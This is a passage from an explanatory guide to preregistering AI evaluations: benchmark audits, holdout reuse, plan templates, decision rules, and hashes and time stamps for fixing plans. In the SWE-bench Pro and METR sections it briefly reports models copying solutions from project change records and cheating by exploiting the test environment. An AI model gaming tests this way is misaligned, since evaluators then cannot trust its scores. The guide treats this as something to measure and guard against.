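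OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated each flagged task by running tests and inspecting the code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public tasks). In a second review, five engineers judged each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

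This audit also looked for tests that were too lenient, and the scores suggest that this check was needed. A model that scores 80.3% passes about 587 tasks, but the agents' review left only 531 tasks that it had not found broken, and the engineers' review left 482. The model must therefore have passed at least 56 of the tasks the agents listed as broken, and at least 105 of those the engineers listed. Lenient tests may explain some of these passes, and copying may explain others. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models took solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

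A team can't list undiscovered defects in advance, but its plan can describe how the team will look for them. Reviewers should check all the tasks or a random sample, not just those that a model failed. They should also reach a first judgement on each task before seeing any model's attempt. The engineers in the OpenAI audit did this by starting from the problem statement, the tests and the reference solution. The team can then report both the original score and the score without the rejected tasks.

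### Logs, separate tasks and rules for changes

Evaluators can make exploration much more informative without pretending that they planned it. The simplest step is to have the harness log every run automatically, including runs that crashed or were stopped early. Each entry should give the date, model version, prompt, settings and score, and whoever changes something should add a sentence explaining why. In the hypothetical week above, the log would show that the team raised the time limit because the harness had cut off 15 runs. Vaccaro similarly notes that a researcher who tries 15 prompts before registering one may have done nothing wrong, but that readers need to know about the other 14.

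Before exploring, the team should also set some tasks aside at random and not use them until it has a claim to test. Similar tasks, such as bugs from the same piece of software, should go in the same set. Otherwise, the team will explore tasks that closely resemble the ones it later uses to test its claim. Out of 300 tasks, it might use 100 for exploration and keep 200 for confirmation.

The split makes the final estimate less precise. Near a 50% success rate, the standard error is 2.9 percentage points with all 300 tasks and 3.5 points with 200, so the 95% margin of error grows from 5.7 to 6.9 points. But the split avoids the bias from selecting and testing a prompt on the same tasks. If a team picked the highest-scoring of ten equally good prompts using all 300 tasks, that bias would average about 4.4 points with independent scores, or 3.1 points with a correlation of 0.5. The split is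 usually worthwhile for a team that intends to try many variants, but not for one with a single prompt to test.

Some changes will still be necessary during the confirmatory run. A team can decide beforehand which changes to permit, how many to make and who must approve them. It might allow repairs after a server crash or a timeout, provided it diagnoses the fault without looking at the scores and reruns every system under the same conditions. Rewriting a prompt because the score was disappointing would count as further exploration.

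Zhao, Chen and Chen (2026), in *AEGIX PULSE*, followed rules of this kind when testing their company's system for writing social media posts. They treated every case they had already examined as diagnostic only, limited the number of changes to the system, and kept all failed attempts. The rules also barred them from tuning the system on the final test set after seeing it and then presenting that set again as independent confirmation. They still described two non-significant improvements (adjusted p = 0.12 and 0.24) as "encouraging", but they reported the p-values and the fact that human reviewers did not consistently confirm the effects an AI grader had found, so readers can discount that description.

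### Reusing a held-out test set

A held-out test set normally gives an unbiased score only once. If a team changes its prompt in response to the score and tests again on the same tasks, it has begun to fit the prompt to those tasks. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how misleading the later scores can be. The researchers generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no method could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst picked attributes that seemed related to the label in both sets, combined 500 of them, and measured an accuracy of over 63% on the same held-out examples.

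Dwork and colleagues proposed an algorithm called Thresholdout, which controls what the analyst can learn from the held-out data. The analyst can study the training data freely and then asks the algorithm to check a measurement, such as a classifier's accuracy:

1. The algorithm calculates the measurement on both the training data and the held-out data.
2. If the two values differ by less than a threshold, which it varies slightly at random, it returns the training value. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
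3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out value with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

An analyst who learns so little about the held-out examples can hardly tailor a method to them. Dwork and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − β, all m answers will be within τ of the truth until the analyst has overfitted B times. For this it is enough that the number of held-out examples is proportional to

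B × ln(m/β) / τ²

The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of m, the number of checks, so extra checks add little to it. Allowing for more overfitting or requiring more precision adds far more. For 100 checks, a budget of ten, an error of at most 5 points and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 30,000 examples, which the proof multiplies by a constant of over 1,000. In practice the method can work with far fewer. In the experiment with random labels, looser settings prevented overfitting with 10,000 held-out examples. When the researchers made 20 attributes informative, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

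Few tests of AI agents have even 10,000 tasks. With 100 tasks for discovery and 200 held out, the gap between the two scores has a standard error of about 6 points. Even without overfitting, the gap would therefore exceed the experiment's 4-point threshold for signaling overfitting about half the time, which would quickly exhaust the budget. The proof also assumes that the examples are independent draws from one population, which may not be true of 20 bugs from the same program.

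Teams with small benchmarks can apply the principle by having someone outside the team hold the tasks, release only a few scores and publish the number released. *FrontierMath Tier 4*, from the research institute Epoch AI, describes a partial version of this for very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI withheld the other 20. Those 20 problems give only a rough check, since the standard error is 11 percentage points when the success rate is near 50%.

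### A registered follow-up

When exploration produces an important claim, the team can register a test of it on tasks it has not used, or on a model that does not yet exist. METR, for example, believes the wording of task instructions affects how often a model cheats. A follow-up could randomly assign each run either the usual instructions or a version that explicitly forbids exploiting the test environment. The outcome would be the share of runs in which the model cheated, as judged by readers who don't know which instructions it received. If the true rates were 30% and 20%, the team would need about 290 independent runs with each wording for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

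The plan for such a test would fit on a page, and nobody could have written it before reading transcripts of the model cheating.

### Fixed budgets and open-ended attempts: FrontierMath Erdős

Evaluators can also publish planned and exploratory results side by side if they keep the scores separate. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, does this with 68 unsolved conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. AI systems had already solved several open problems, but the public usually heard only about the successes, not how many problems the systems had attempted or how much the attempts had cost. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose the 68 for their interest and difficulty. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets software check every step of a proof.

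Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reported results on 1 September for five models, each given one attempt per problem with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four solved none. The paper mentions no registered plan, so readers must trust that the researchers set these limits before the first run. For later models, the published protocol will serve as a plan.

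Adamczewski and Bloom had to make one correction afterwards. OpenAI had not yet published GPT-6 Astra's prices, so they measured its spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. Attempts that appeared to reach the $300 limit had cost $545 to $572. They recalculated every cost and stopped counting a third solution, a disproof of Erdős's first problem, because it had cost $405. They concede that the correction is imperfect, since the model could check its remaining budget as it worked and might have spent it differently if it had been given the true figure.

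The researchers gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts outside the official run, with larger budgets and different settings. Across all attempts, it solved five of the 68 problems. These attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. Epoch AI lists these results in a separate table and says twice that they are not a benchmark score. Reporting five out of 68 as the score would have more than doubled it and credited GPT-6 Astra for extra attempts that the other models did not get.

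The open-ended attempts also help readers interpret the official result. Two successes against none is weak evidence that one model is better than another. If two models were equally good and solved two problems between them, a given model would get both successes about a quarter of the time. But across all its attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved one of its two official problems six times out of six and the other four times out of four, so its official successes were probably not luck. It solved two of the additional problems only once in three attempts.

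Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, keeps the same separation while others also attempt the problems. By 29 October, AI systems or people had solved 17 of the 68 problems, and many of those solutions came from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. The page lists solutions separately according to whether they came from the official runs, Epoch AI's other attempts or outside Epoch AI. Only the official runs count towards a model's score.

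## Writing the plan for an AI evaluation

A registered plan constrains a team only if an outsider could tell whether the team followed it. "We will test whether better elicitation improves the agent's performance" is too vague, because almost any experiment would fit it.

Suppose a team has 400 small programs, each with one known security flaw, and an AI agent that tries to find and explain the flaw. The team wants to know whether a new elicitation method gets better results from the agent. With the standard method, the agent examines the program and submits an answer. With the review method, it must also check its answer against a list of common mistakes before submitting it. The team could fill in each field of its plan vaguely or in a way that binds it:

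| Field | Vague entry | Binding entry |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and quantity | The review method improves performance | The share of the 400 flaws found with the review method, minus the share found with the standard method |
| Model | A leading language model | The full version name, the sampling settings and the dates of access |
| Prompts | We will ask the agent to find the flaw | Every prompt word for word, including the list of common mistakes |
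| Harness and tools | A standard harness | A named version of the code; the agent can read files and run the program, but has no internet access |
| Computing budget | Enough time to finish | 500,000 tokens and one hour per program with either method, including the review |
| Tasks and repeats | Several hundred programs, run a few times | All 400 programs on an attached list, run once with each method |
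| Grader | A language model will mark the answers | The grader's version and prompt; experts who don't know the method also mark 100 answers from each, and mark all the rest if the grader disagrees with them on more than 10 of either 100 |
| Invalid answers and refusals | We will exclude unusable runs | Refusals and runs that exceed the budget count as failures; after a server crash, the team reruns that program with both methods |
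| Analysis | We will compare the methods | The difference between the two shares, with a 95% interval for paired results, calculated by an attached script |
| Decision rule | We will see whether the gain is meaningful | A stated conclusion for every possible result |
| Pilot history | We did some preliminary testing | Six versions of the list, tried on 40 other programs, with all the scores |
| Exploratory work | Other analyses as appropriate | Results by type of flaw and by programming language, labelled exploratory |

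### The claim and the setup

The claim comes first because it determines what the team has to measure. "The review method is better" could mean that it finds more flaws, finds each one at a lower cost or raises fewer false alarms. A method could easily do better on one of these measures and worse on another.

The claim also depends on how the team chose its tasks. If the developers of the test dropped 50 programs on which the review method did badly, a later comparison on the remaining 400 would be biased even if everyone followed the plan. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting on evaluations, therefore includes a question about whether the developers registered a plan before they finished building the test. That early plan should state the intended claims, the types of task, the criteria for selecting or excluding tasks, and whether evaluators can only query the model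 or can also inspect its internal workings.

A model's name may not identify it, because companies sometimes change a model's behaviour without renaming it. Vaccaro asks researchers to register the exact version and, for a model accessed through a company's servers, the interface version and the date of access. For a model they run themselves, researchers should identify the exact file and any compression. If the model doesn't exist yet, the plan needs a rule for choosing it. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, for example, accepted mid-tier conversational models from four companies but excluded "mini" and "lite" versions.

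Vaccaro wants the plan to include every prompt in full, with the system message and any worked examples, because a paraphrase hides small changes that can affect the model's behaviour. If the agent retrieves documents, the plan should also identify the collection and explain how the software ranks and filters them.

The plan also needs to account for computing. If the review method got an extra 100,000 tokens for its final check, any gain might come from the additional computing rather than from the list of mistakes. The plan in the table avoids this by holding the review method, including its final check, to the same token limit as the other methods. A team could instead allow the extra tokens and register a claim about the combined effect of the list and the added computing, but it couldn't then attribute a gain to the list alone.

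### Tasks, repeats and grading

Adding tasks usually improves an estimate more than repeating the same ones. If an agent always finds half of the flaws and never finds the other half, running 400 programs once gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, while running 100 programs four times gives 5 points for the same number of runs. Repeats are more useful when results vary from run to run, or when the claim is about reliability. A plan that includes repeats should state whether the team will average them or use another rule, such as counting a task as solved only if every run succeeds.

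An unreliable grader can hide a real difference or create a false one. If the grader rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 10% of incorrect ones, a true gain of 8 points will appear as 6.4 points. Errors that favour one method are worse. Suppose each method gets 45% of answers wrong, but the grader accepts a tenth of the review method's wrong answers because they sound more convincing, and rejects all of the standard method's. The review method will appear 4.5 points better even though it found no more flaws. This is why the experts in the table check the two methods separately. Vaccaro would also have the team register what it will do if graders disagree or a grader model refuses to mark an answer.

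How to treat the agent's own refusals depends on the claim the team is testing. Counting them as failures measures what an ordinary user would get from the agent. Excluding them is meant to measure the agent's underlying skill, but it can mislead if the review step makes the agent refuse more of the hardest tasks. The team could register one treatment as its main analysis and report the other alongside it.

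### Pilot tests and the choice of sample size

Vaccaro asks researchers to disclose how many prompts and which models they tried during development, and whether the early results influenced their hypotheses. This history also helps readers judge the sample size, because teams usually base it on a pilot.

In the example, the team tried six versions of the list on 40 other programs. With the best version, the agent found eight flaws that it had missed with the standard method, but missed two that it had found with the standard method. The two methods therefore disagreed on 10 of the 40 programs (25%), and the review method's success rate was 15 percentage points higher. Because choosing the best of six versions exaggerates the gain, the team expects a gain of only 8 points in the full study, but still expects the methods to disagree on 25% of tasks.

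Let b be the share of tasks solved only with the review method, and c the share solved only with the standard method. Then

b + c = 0.25 and b − c = 0.08

so b = 0.165 and c = 0.085. Out of 400 tasks, the team expects 66 that the agent solves only with the review method and 34 that it solves only with the standard one. To find the standard error, score each of the 66 tasks as 1, each of the 34 as −1, and the 300 on which the methods agree as 0. The average of these scores is the gain, and their standard deviation is

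√(0.25 − 0.08²) = 0.494

Dividing the standard deviation by √400 gives a standard error of 2.47 percentage points. The 95% interval will exclude zero if the observed gain is more than 1.96 standard errors, or about 4.8 points. The expected gain of 8 points is 1.28 standard errors above that threshold. If the true gain is 8 points and the observed gain is normally distributed around it, the observed gain has about a 90% chance of exceeding 4.8 points, so the study has about 90% power.

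Much of this power comes from running both methods on the same tasks. With a different set of 400 tasks for each method and success rates around 50%, the power would be about 62%.

The power also depends on the assumed rate of disagreement. A pilot in which the methods disagree on 10 of 40 programs is compatible with a true rate from about 14% to 40%. At 40%, the power falls to 72%, and the team would need about 650 tasks to restore it to 90%. A careful plan would report both calculations so that readers don't take the 90% as guaranteed.

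### A decision rule before the result

The review method costs about twice as much to run, because the agent uses more of its token allowance. The team decides that a gain of 5 points would justify using it everywhere, and registers a conclusion for each possible result:

| 95% interval for the gain | Conclusion | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely above 5 points | The review method is better by enough to justify its cost | Use it in all evaluations |
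| Entirely above 0, but not entirely above 5 | The review method is better, but the gain may not justify its cost | Use it only in safety tests, where missing an ability matters most |
| Includes 0 | The study found no clear difference | Report the interval and keep the standard method |
| Entirely below 0 | The review method is worse | Stop using it |

When the team runs the study, the agent finds 66 flaws only with the review method and 34 only with the standard one, a gain of 32 out of 400, or 8 points. The 95% interval is 8 ± 1.96 × 2.47, or about 3.2 to 12.8 points. Under the rule, the team can report that the review method is better, but should use it only in safety tests. Without the rule, someone could have switched every evaluation to the more expensive method on the grounds that 8 is more than 5.

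The calculation, which the team could have done before spending anything, also shows that the study has too few tasks. Even if the true gain is 8 points, the study has only about a 23% chance of producing an interval entirely above 5 points. It would need about 2,840 tasks to have a 90% chance.

Researchers have to make some decisions partway through a study. Vaccaro's template allows staged plans, provided that researchers write the rules beforehand. For example, they might plan to lengthen the context by 500 tokens if a pilot shows accuracy below 20%, and to switch to harder questions from a reserve set if it shows accuracy above 90%. Each rule specifies the trigger and the response, so researchers don't have to decide what to do after they see the score.

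### What three templates ask for

The three main templates for AI research suit different kinds of work. Van Miltenburg and colleagues wrote separate forms for engineering experiments, linguistic analyses, reproductions, new datasets and literature surveys. Their form for engineering experiments covers software libraries and hardware, which can affect results when researchers train a model themselves. Researchers also use it to report how well they know the dataset and how far that knowledge has shaped their hypotheses. For a reproduction, researchers must define success, give a margin of error and decide how long to wait for the original authors to answer questions.

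Van Miltenburg and colleagues also include questions about error analysis, in which researchers examine a system's mistakes by hand. Researchers should state which errors they expect and how they will choose the outputs to examine. Otherwise they can easily pick a few amusing failures and present them as typical. The forms date from 2021, before most evaluations involved prompting a chatbot or agent. The form for engineering experiments has no questions about prompts, tools or refusals.

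Vaccaro's template fills those gaps. It also requires researchers to state that they have not begun collecting data and to say whether they will share the model's raw outputs. A researcher could lie about either, but a false statement is more serious than an omission.

PREP-Eval, the protocol by Carro and colleagues, covers a whole evaluation project in six phases:

1. Setting the goals and objectives
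2. Designing the evaluation
3. Writing the project plan, which ends with preregistration
4. Collecting the data
5. Analysing the data
6. Drawing conclusions and completing the registration with a final report

Carro and colleagues distinguish the purpose of a project from its technical objectives. A company's purpose might be to decide whether to buy an agent that checks code, and its technical objective might be to measure the share of flaws the agent finds. If nobody states the purpose, the team might measure flaws found when the company cares mainly about false alarms. Under their protocol, evaluators also justify their choice of method, list their resources and prepare for possible problems. Its outline lets them decide how much technical detail to register, so a team could complete every step before registration without settling on a prompt.

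| Template | Best suited to | Distinctive questions | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Miltenburg and colleagues | Language research, especially training and comparing models | Familiarity with the data, error analysis, what counts as a successful reproduction | Prompts, agents' tools and refusals |
| Vaccaro | Experiments on the behaviour of models and agents | Exact prompts, retries, pilot history, a statement that data collection has not begun | The practical decision that the result will inform |
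| Carro and colleagues | Evaluations that a company or regulator will rely on | Purpose, resources, risks, justification of the method, a final review | Exact settings, unless the team adds them |

The templates also treat pilot tests differently. Vaccaro expects researchers to run pilots first and disclose them in the plan. Carro and colleagues put pilots in phase four, after registration, and let evaluators adjust the protocol if they document the changes. Early registration records the team's original intentions, but the plan may need to change once the team tests the model. A team can combine the two approaches by registering before the pilot, filing one amended plan after it, and keeping the pilot tasks out of the main study.

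In phase five of the protocol, evaluators explore the data for unexpected patterns and adjust the analysis plan before they run the analysis. Even if they document the change, their main result may then depend on what they saw. As an extra safeguard, they should run the registered analysis unchanged and report any adjusted version separately.

For most tests of a model or agent, Vaccaro's template is the best starting point, with van Miltenburg and colleagues' questions added if the team will analyse errors. PREP-Eval suits commissioned work where several people must agree on its purpose. Carro and colleagues advise against using PREP-Eval for very short projects, purely exploratory work and routine evaluations with settled methods, and consider it less suitable for uplift studies. None of the three papers tests whether its questions lead to more binding plans, so these recommendations rest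 on reasoning and examples.

### Preregistration at the UK AI Security Institute

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024 by the British government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), describes how the institute uses preregistration. According to the institute, evaluators often have to work quickly because a company is about to release the model, so its staff design the experiments and draft the report of the results before they begin setting up the model. This gives research directors and outside advisers time to check the work.

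The institute's plan covers the risk being studied, the tasks, the scoring, the analysis and the headline claims the staff expect to make. It also includes a protocol for elicitation, but not the final prompts, setup or settings. This is nearly the opposite of Vaccaro's approach, but it makes sense because the staff cannot know which prompt will work best on a model they have never used, and a weak prompt chosen in advance could make a dangerous model look safe.

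A plan can limit the search for a prompt. For example, evaluators could agree to try up to 20 prompts over three days on 100 practice tasks, then run the highest-scoring one once on 300 other tasks. UK AISI already separates the tasks it uses for elicitation from those it uses for testing. If a protocol has no rule for ending the search, evaluators can stop whenever they like the score.

The institute was also piloting tests in stages. Automated tests take a few days, and a "concerning or surprising" result leads to one or two weeks of further work, including manual elicitation. Another such result can lead to several weeks of testing by experts, sometimes with an uplift study. People could disagree about which results are "concerning or surprising", so a plan could set a binding trigger, such as a score more than 10 points above that of any earlier model.

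Drafting the headline claims early shows whether the planned tests could support them. But evaluators who draft only the headline they expect may become attached to it, so they should draft one for each possible outcome. The post doesn't mention filing plans in a public registry, so outsiders may be unable to compare a plan with the finished report. Without that comparison, the institute's practice is still useful for quality control but is weaker evidence against selective reporting.

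### Two sets of recommendations from 2025

RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), by Patricia Paskov and colleagues, collects good practices for testing general-purpose AI. It covers uplift studies and benchmarks, and groups its suggestions into design, implementation, execution and documentation stages. Its intended readers include companies whose models must be evaluated under the EU's AI Act. Carro and colleagues, who include Paskov, report that it recommends preregistration at the design stage as a gold standard. They add that it gives few details on how to preregister, which is partly why they wrote PREP-Eval.

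*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for what AI companies should disclose when they test models for dangerous chemical and biological abilities. Its 28 criteria cover details such as the number of questions, the grader, the elicitation and the comparison with human experts. A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. The standard assesses only the reporting, so a clear report of a bad test could score well.

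The standard encourages preregistration but doesn't require it. To earn full credit on one criterion, a company must state which scores would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, justify those thresholds, and say whether it chose them before or after running the test. McCaslin and colleagues say that evaluators should choose them before, to promote impartiality, but a company that admits to choosing them afterwards can still earn full credit. Another criterion covers what would prove the company's conclusions wrong, and whether the company registered those conditions.

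In the paper's example answer, an imaginary company registers with an outside body that a score below 60% on a multiple-choice test will count as strong evidence that its model lacks expert skill in solving laboratory problems. The test is easier than real laboratory work, and science undergraduates score 60%, so a model that does worse probably lacks the skill. A score of 60% or more would be only weak evidence of the skill and would lead to further tests. This rule is much more informative than a single pass mark because it treats failing an easy test as stronger evidence than passing one.

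The rule still needs to allow for chance. On a test with 100 questions, a score of 55% has a 95% interval from about 45% to 65%, so the model's true rate could be above the 60% threshold. If the company required the whole interval to be below the threshold, the model would have to score 50% or less. The company should decide before the test whether the rule applies to the score or the whole interval, since it could otherwise pick the version that clears its model.

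Details of some AI evaluations could help people make weapons. McCaslin and colleagues allow companies to leave such details out of the public report if they share them with an independent body, which confirms what it received. Carro and colleagues similarly allow evaluators to register a plan privately and share it with a trusted outsider. A private plan is much more credible if the outsider can later compare it with the report.

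### Plans without a significance test

One objection is that preregistration favours studies that end in a significance test, whereas much AI research aims to estimate or predict something. Vaccaro replies that researchers can register the quantity they want to estimate, the metric, the data split and the decision threshold. The flaw-finding study needs no p-value because its main result is an estimate with an interval. This is more useful to the team than p = 0.001 because it shows how large the gain might be.

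In Carro and colleagues' similarly broad protocol, the main result can be a benchmark score, a model that predicts how well a system will do on new tasks, or an estimate of risk. They apply it even to red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. The testers would estimate how likely each failure is and how much harm it would do, rather than collect as many failures as possible.

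An AI evaluation needs a plan even if it doesn't use significance tests, because reporting only the best of several prompts would still exaggerate the gain. Registration forms that assume every study has a hypothesis to accept or reject need improvement, but evaluations without such a hypothesis are still worth registering.

### Registering many specifications

Another objection is that any single specification is arbitrary. The 400-program study tests one model, one list of common mistakes and one budget, and registering those choices in advance doesn't make them representative. Vaccaro accepts this limitation, but points out that the plan at least shows which specification was tested and prevents the team from quietly trying others until one gives the result they want.

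A team can go further by registering a multiverse analysis, which means running and reporting every specification in a defined set. In the example, it might use three versions of the list, two computing budgets and two graders, making 12 specifications. Each budget requires four sets of 400 runs, one for each version of the list and one for the standard method, which doesn't use the list. Both graders can mark the same answers, so the total is 3,200 runs, compared with 800 in the original study.

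The plan must also contain a rule for summarising the results. If the 12 gains ranged from −2 to 11 points and averaged 6, a team without a rule could truthfully report either an average gain of 6 points or a method that sometimes makes the agent worse. Vaccaro mentions several possible rules:

| Summary | What the team reports | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification curve | Every result, in order from lowest to highest | To show how far the answer depends on the specification |
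| Pooled estimate | The average gain and how much it varies between specifications, from one statistical model | To predict the gain in similar conditions |
| Worst case | The least favourable result | To support a claim that must hold in every condition |

The lowest of many results is partly due to bad luck, so the worst case tends to understate the true gain. If the true gain were 8 points in all 12 specifications, and each independent estimate had a standard error of 2.5 points, the lowest estimate would average only about 4 points. Using the same tasks for every specification reduces this bias, but the team should still allow for it or repeat the worst specification on new tasks. Because the specifications share tasks, 12 positive results are also weaker evidence than 12 independent ones would be.

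A team could still fill the set with prompts that it expects to work, but readers can see every specification and object to the selection. If all 12 gains are close to 8 points, an arbitrary choice among them is not a serious problem.

*When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) recommends registering the full set of evaluation conditions when comparing prediction models. Researchers then allow ties, including for first place, instead of forcing every model into a ranking. A large plan can involve a lot of work. The paper's researchers logged 147 amendments and had to halt four defective launches. They report that they verified every amendment, disclosed those affecting the hypotheses where they used them, and kept all the negative results. The record is thorough, but few readers will check 147 changes, and a smaller set of conditions might have been easier to follow. A team can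 avoid some amendments by running every specification on a few spare tasks before registering the plan.

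## Fixing the plan when the model can already be run

A researcher studying a language model that is already available can run the whole study, keep the results private, then register the plan and run the study again. The registration will look the same as an honest one. In a medical trial, by contrast, nobody can know the results before doctors have treated the patients.

How much the second run is worth depends on what it shares with the first. Imagine a researcher who wants to show that a chatbot gives women more cautious investment advice than men, although on average it treats them alike. The researcher secretly tries 20 wordings of the question on 100 fictional investors, finds one with p = 0.03 and registers it. There are then three possibilities:

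- If the registered test uses the same 100 investors and a temperature of 0, the chatbot will give almost the same answers, so the test will "confirm" the result nearly automatically.
- If the researcher writes 100 new investors and the first result was luck, the test will reach significance again only about 5% of the time.
- If that wording happens to nudge this particular chatbot, the result will hold up with new investors too. But it is a fact about one wording and one model, and says little about how chatbots advise women.

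### Is registration pointless when runs are cheap?

In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) use language models in place of people in economic experiments. Their objection to registering runs that cost a dollar, which Vaccaro quotes, is about these experiments. The experiments in the first version of the paper, which Horton (2023) wrote alone, cost about $50 in total.

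The objection is reasonable for the use they have in mind. They regard these simulations as closer to economic theory than to empirical research, and recommend them mainly for trying out ideas before an experiment on people. The experiment on people is then the one that needs a registered plan. Vaccaro is mostly concerned with experiments on the model's own behaviour, where no later study of people will correct a mistake.

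For those experiments, a rough calculation supports Vaccaro's reply that low cost makes registration more necessary. A researcher testing an effect that doesn't exist needs on average 20 independent attempts to get p below 0.05. If each attempt costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, that comes to $20 and ten minutes. If each attempt needed 200 people paid $2 each, the same search would cost $8,000.

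As a different safeguard, Horton and colleagues vary the experiment widely and make it easy for others to rerun. In one simulation, they asked GPT-4 to play people with different political views and judge whether a shop may raise the price of snow shovels after a storm. Agents with left-wing views called the increase unfair more often than those with right-wing views. To see whether this depended on the wording, the researchers translated the question into ten languages and had GPT-4 write ten versions about other goods and events, plus ten more meant to produce different answers. The overall pattern held, although in the translated versions "liberal" agents were slightly more tolerant of price rises than moderates. The researchers also offer software that reruns every experiment on other models, and they disclose a financial interest in the company behind it.

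Thirty variations are much more convincing than one, but the researchers still chose which kinds of variation to try and report. Vaccaro adds that relying on others to rerun published code gives the work to the wrong people. Reviewers have tight deadlines and would have to pay for the runs, while the original researchers already know what they tried.

Anyone who can run an experiment for a dollar can also run it before registering it, and Vaccaro's reply doesn't solve this problem. The disclosures that Vaccaro's template requires make lying riskier, but they can't expose runs that a researcher never mentions.

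### What time stamps, hashes and locked files prove

Several technical devices can fix a plan so that nobody can quietly change it later:

| Device | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Time stamp from a registry | The plan existed on that date, and any later version is visible as such | Whether the researcher had already run the study or filed other plans |
| Published hash | The file that the researcher later reveals is the one behind the hash | The date, unless an outsider recorded when the hash appeared; hashes of other plans |
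| Locked version in a public code repository | Which version the researcher locked, and what changed afterwards | The true date, unless someone outside kept a copy; runs made elsewhere |
| Private plan held by a third party | The plan's date and contents, to the third party | Whether the public can trust the third party; earlier runs |

A hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from a file. The common SHA-256 method produces 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A researcher can therefore publish a plan's hash today and reveal the plan a year later, and readers can check that the plan hasn't changed. But someone could publish the hashes of ten different plans in different places and later reveal only the plan that worked.

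Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, combined a hash with a code repository. The study tested whether models could work out the laws of unfamiliar worlds, including one in which force determines an object's speed rather than its acceleration. Language models graded the answers against written criteria, which are easy to reword after an inconvenient result. For each world, Zhang therefore put the predictions, prompts, pass criteria and scoring scripts into a single file before collecting what Zhang calls production data.

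Zhang wrote the plan file's hash into its header and tagged that version in git, a system for tracking changes to code. Whenever anyone submits a change, software recalculates the hash and rejects the change if the two hashes don't match. If Zhang later finds a flaw in the plan, the old file stays in place, a new version gets its own tag and hash, and any results published under the new version must mention the change. The software also checks the model's version name after every answer and stops if it differs from the one specified.

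This is a good defence against careless or silent edits. It is weaker against a determined cheat, who could change both the file and the hash in its header so that the automatic check still passes. The edit would appear in the repository's history, but the owner of a repository can usually rewrite that history, and the dates in it come from the owner's own computer. Filing a copy of the hash with a public registry would fix this. But nothing in a repository can reveal trial runs that a researcher made on another computer before creating the file.

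Evaluators who file a hazardous plan privately with a trusted body can still publish its hash. If that body also writes the test questions and releases them only after receiving the plan, it can vouch that the evaluators had not run the model on those questions before filing the plan, which a time stamp cannot show.

None of the four devices alone proves that no earlier run took place. A developer's usage records might show one, but a researcher could have used a different account or asked a friend to run the model. Jessica Hullman, in *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, concedes that people could lie about what they had already tried, so "it's still an honor system". She warns against treating registration as a stamp of good science. Researchers can instead design the study so that they cannot look early.

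### Registering once before training and again before testing

Hullman helped to develop one such design for studies that train a model to predict something. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, divide the plan into two parts:

1. Before training any model, the researcher registers the question, the outcome to predict, the information the model may use, the data, the measure of success and the rival methods for comparison.
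2. After training and tuning the model, but before opening the test data, the researcher registers the finished method and its settings, declares any earlier access to the test data, and lists any changes to the first part.

A researcher who registered only one plan would have to do it either early, before knowing which method worked, or late, after having had the chance to redefine the problem until it became easy. Hofman and colleagues give the example of predicting how often users will share a social media post. If the task is to predict whether a post will get at least ten shares, a model can be right almost 100% of the time by nearly always predicting "no", because few posts get that many. If the task is to predict the number of shares, the model explains only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both tasks during training and registered only the first could give a misleading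 impression even if the test data stayed sealed.

The researchers tested the plan in 90-minute sessions with six doctoral students who worked on machine learning. Each student had to predict teenage depression from a survey of American school pupils. Before the session, the students received training data in which the researchers had shuffled the answers about depression. They could see how many values were missing and how the answers were distributed, but not which habits were associated with depression. They received the test data only at the end.

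Several students treated the first form as a list of options and had to be reminded to commit to one. Hofman and colleagues think that without the form, several would have tried predicting both a category and a number, then kept whichever looked better in training. One student registered a plan to replace missing answers with the average and kept to it even after deciding that the most common answer would be better.

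At the end, the researchers asked the students what they would do if the test score were disappointing. Three would have kept to the plan. The other three described changing the model and testing it on the same data again, which inflates scores. Two of those three also thought they should be able to keep updating the registration, even though they had heard an explanation of its purpose shortly before.

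Six students from one department can't show how often a two-part plan changes what researchers do, especially without a comparison group. But the sessions do show why the form alone isn't enough. The students couldn't open the test data early because the researchers hadn't given it to them. If the data had been on the students' own computers, the second form would have been just another promise not to look at it early.

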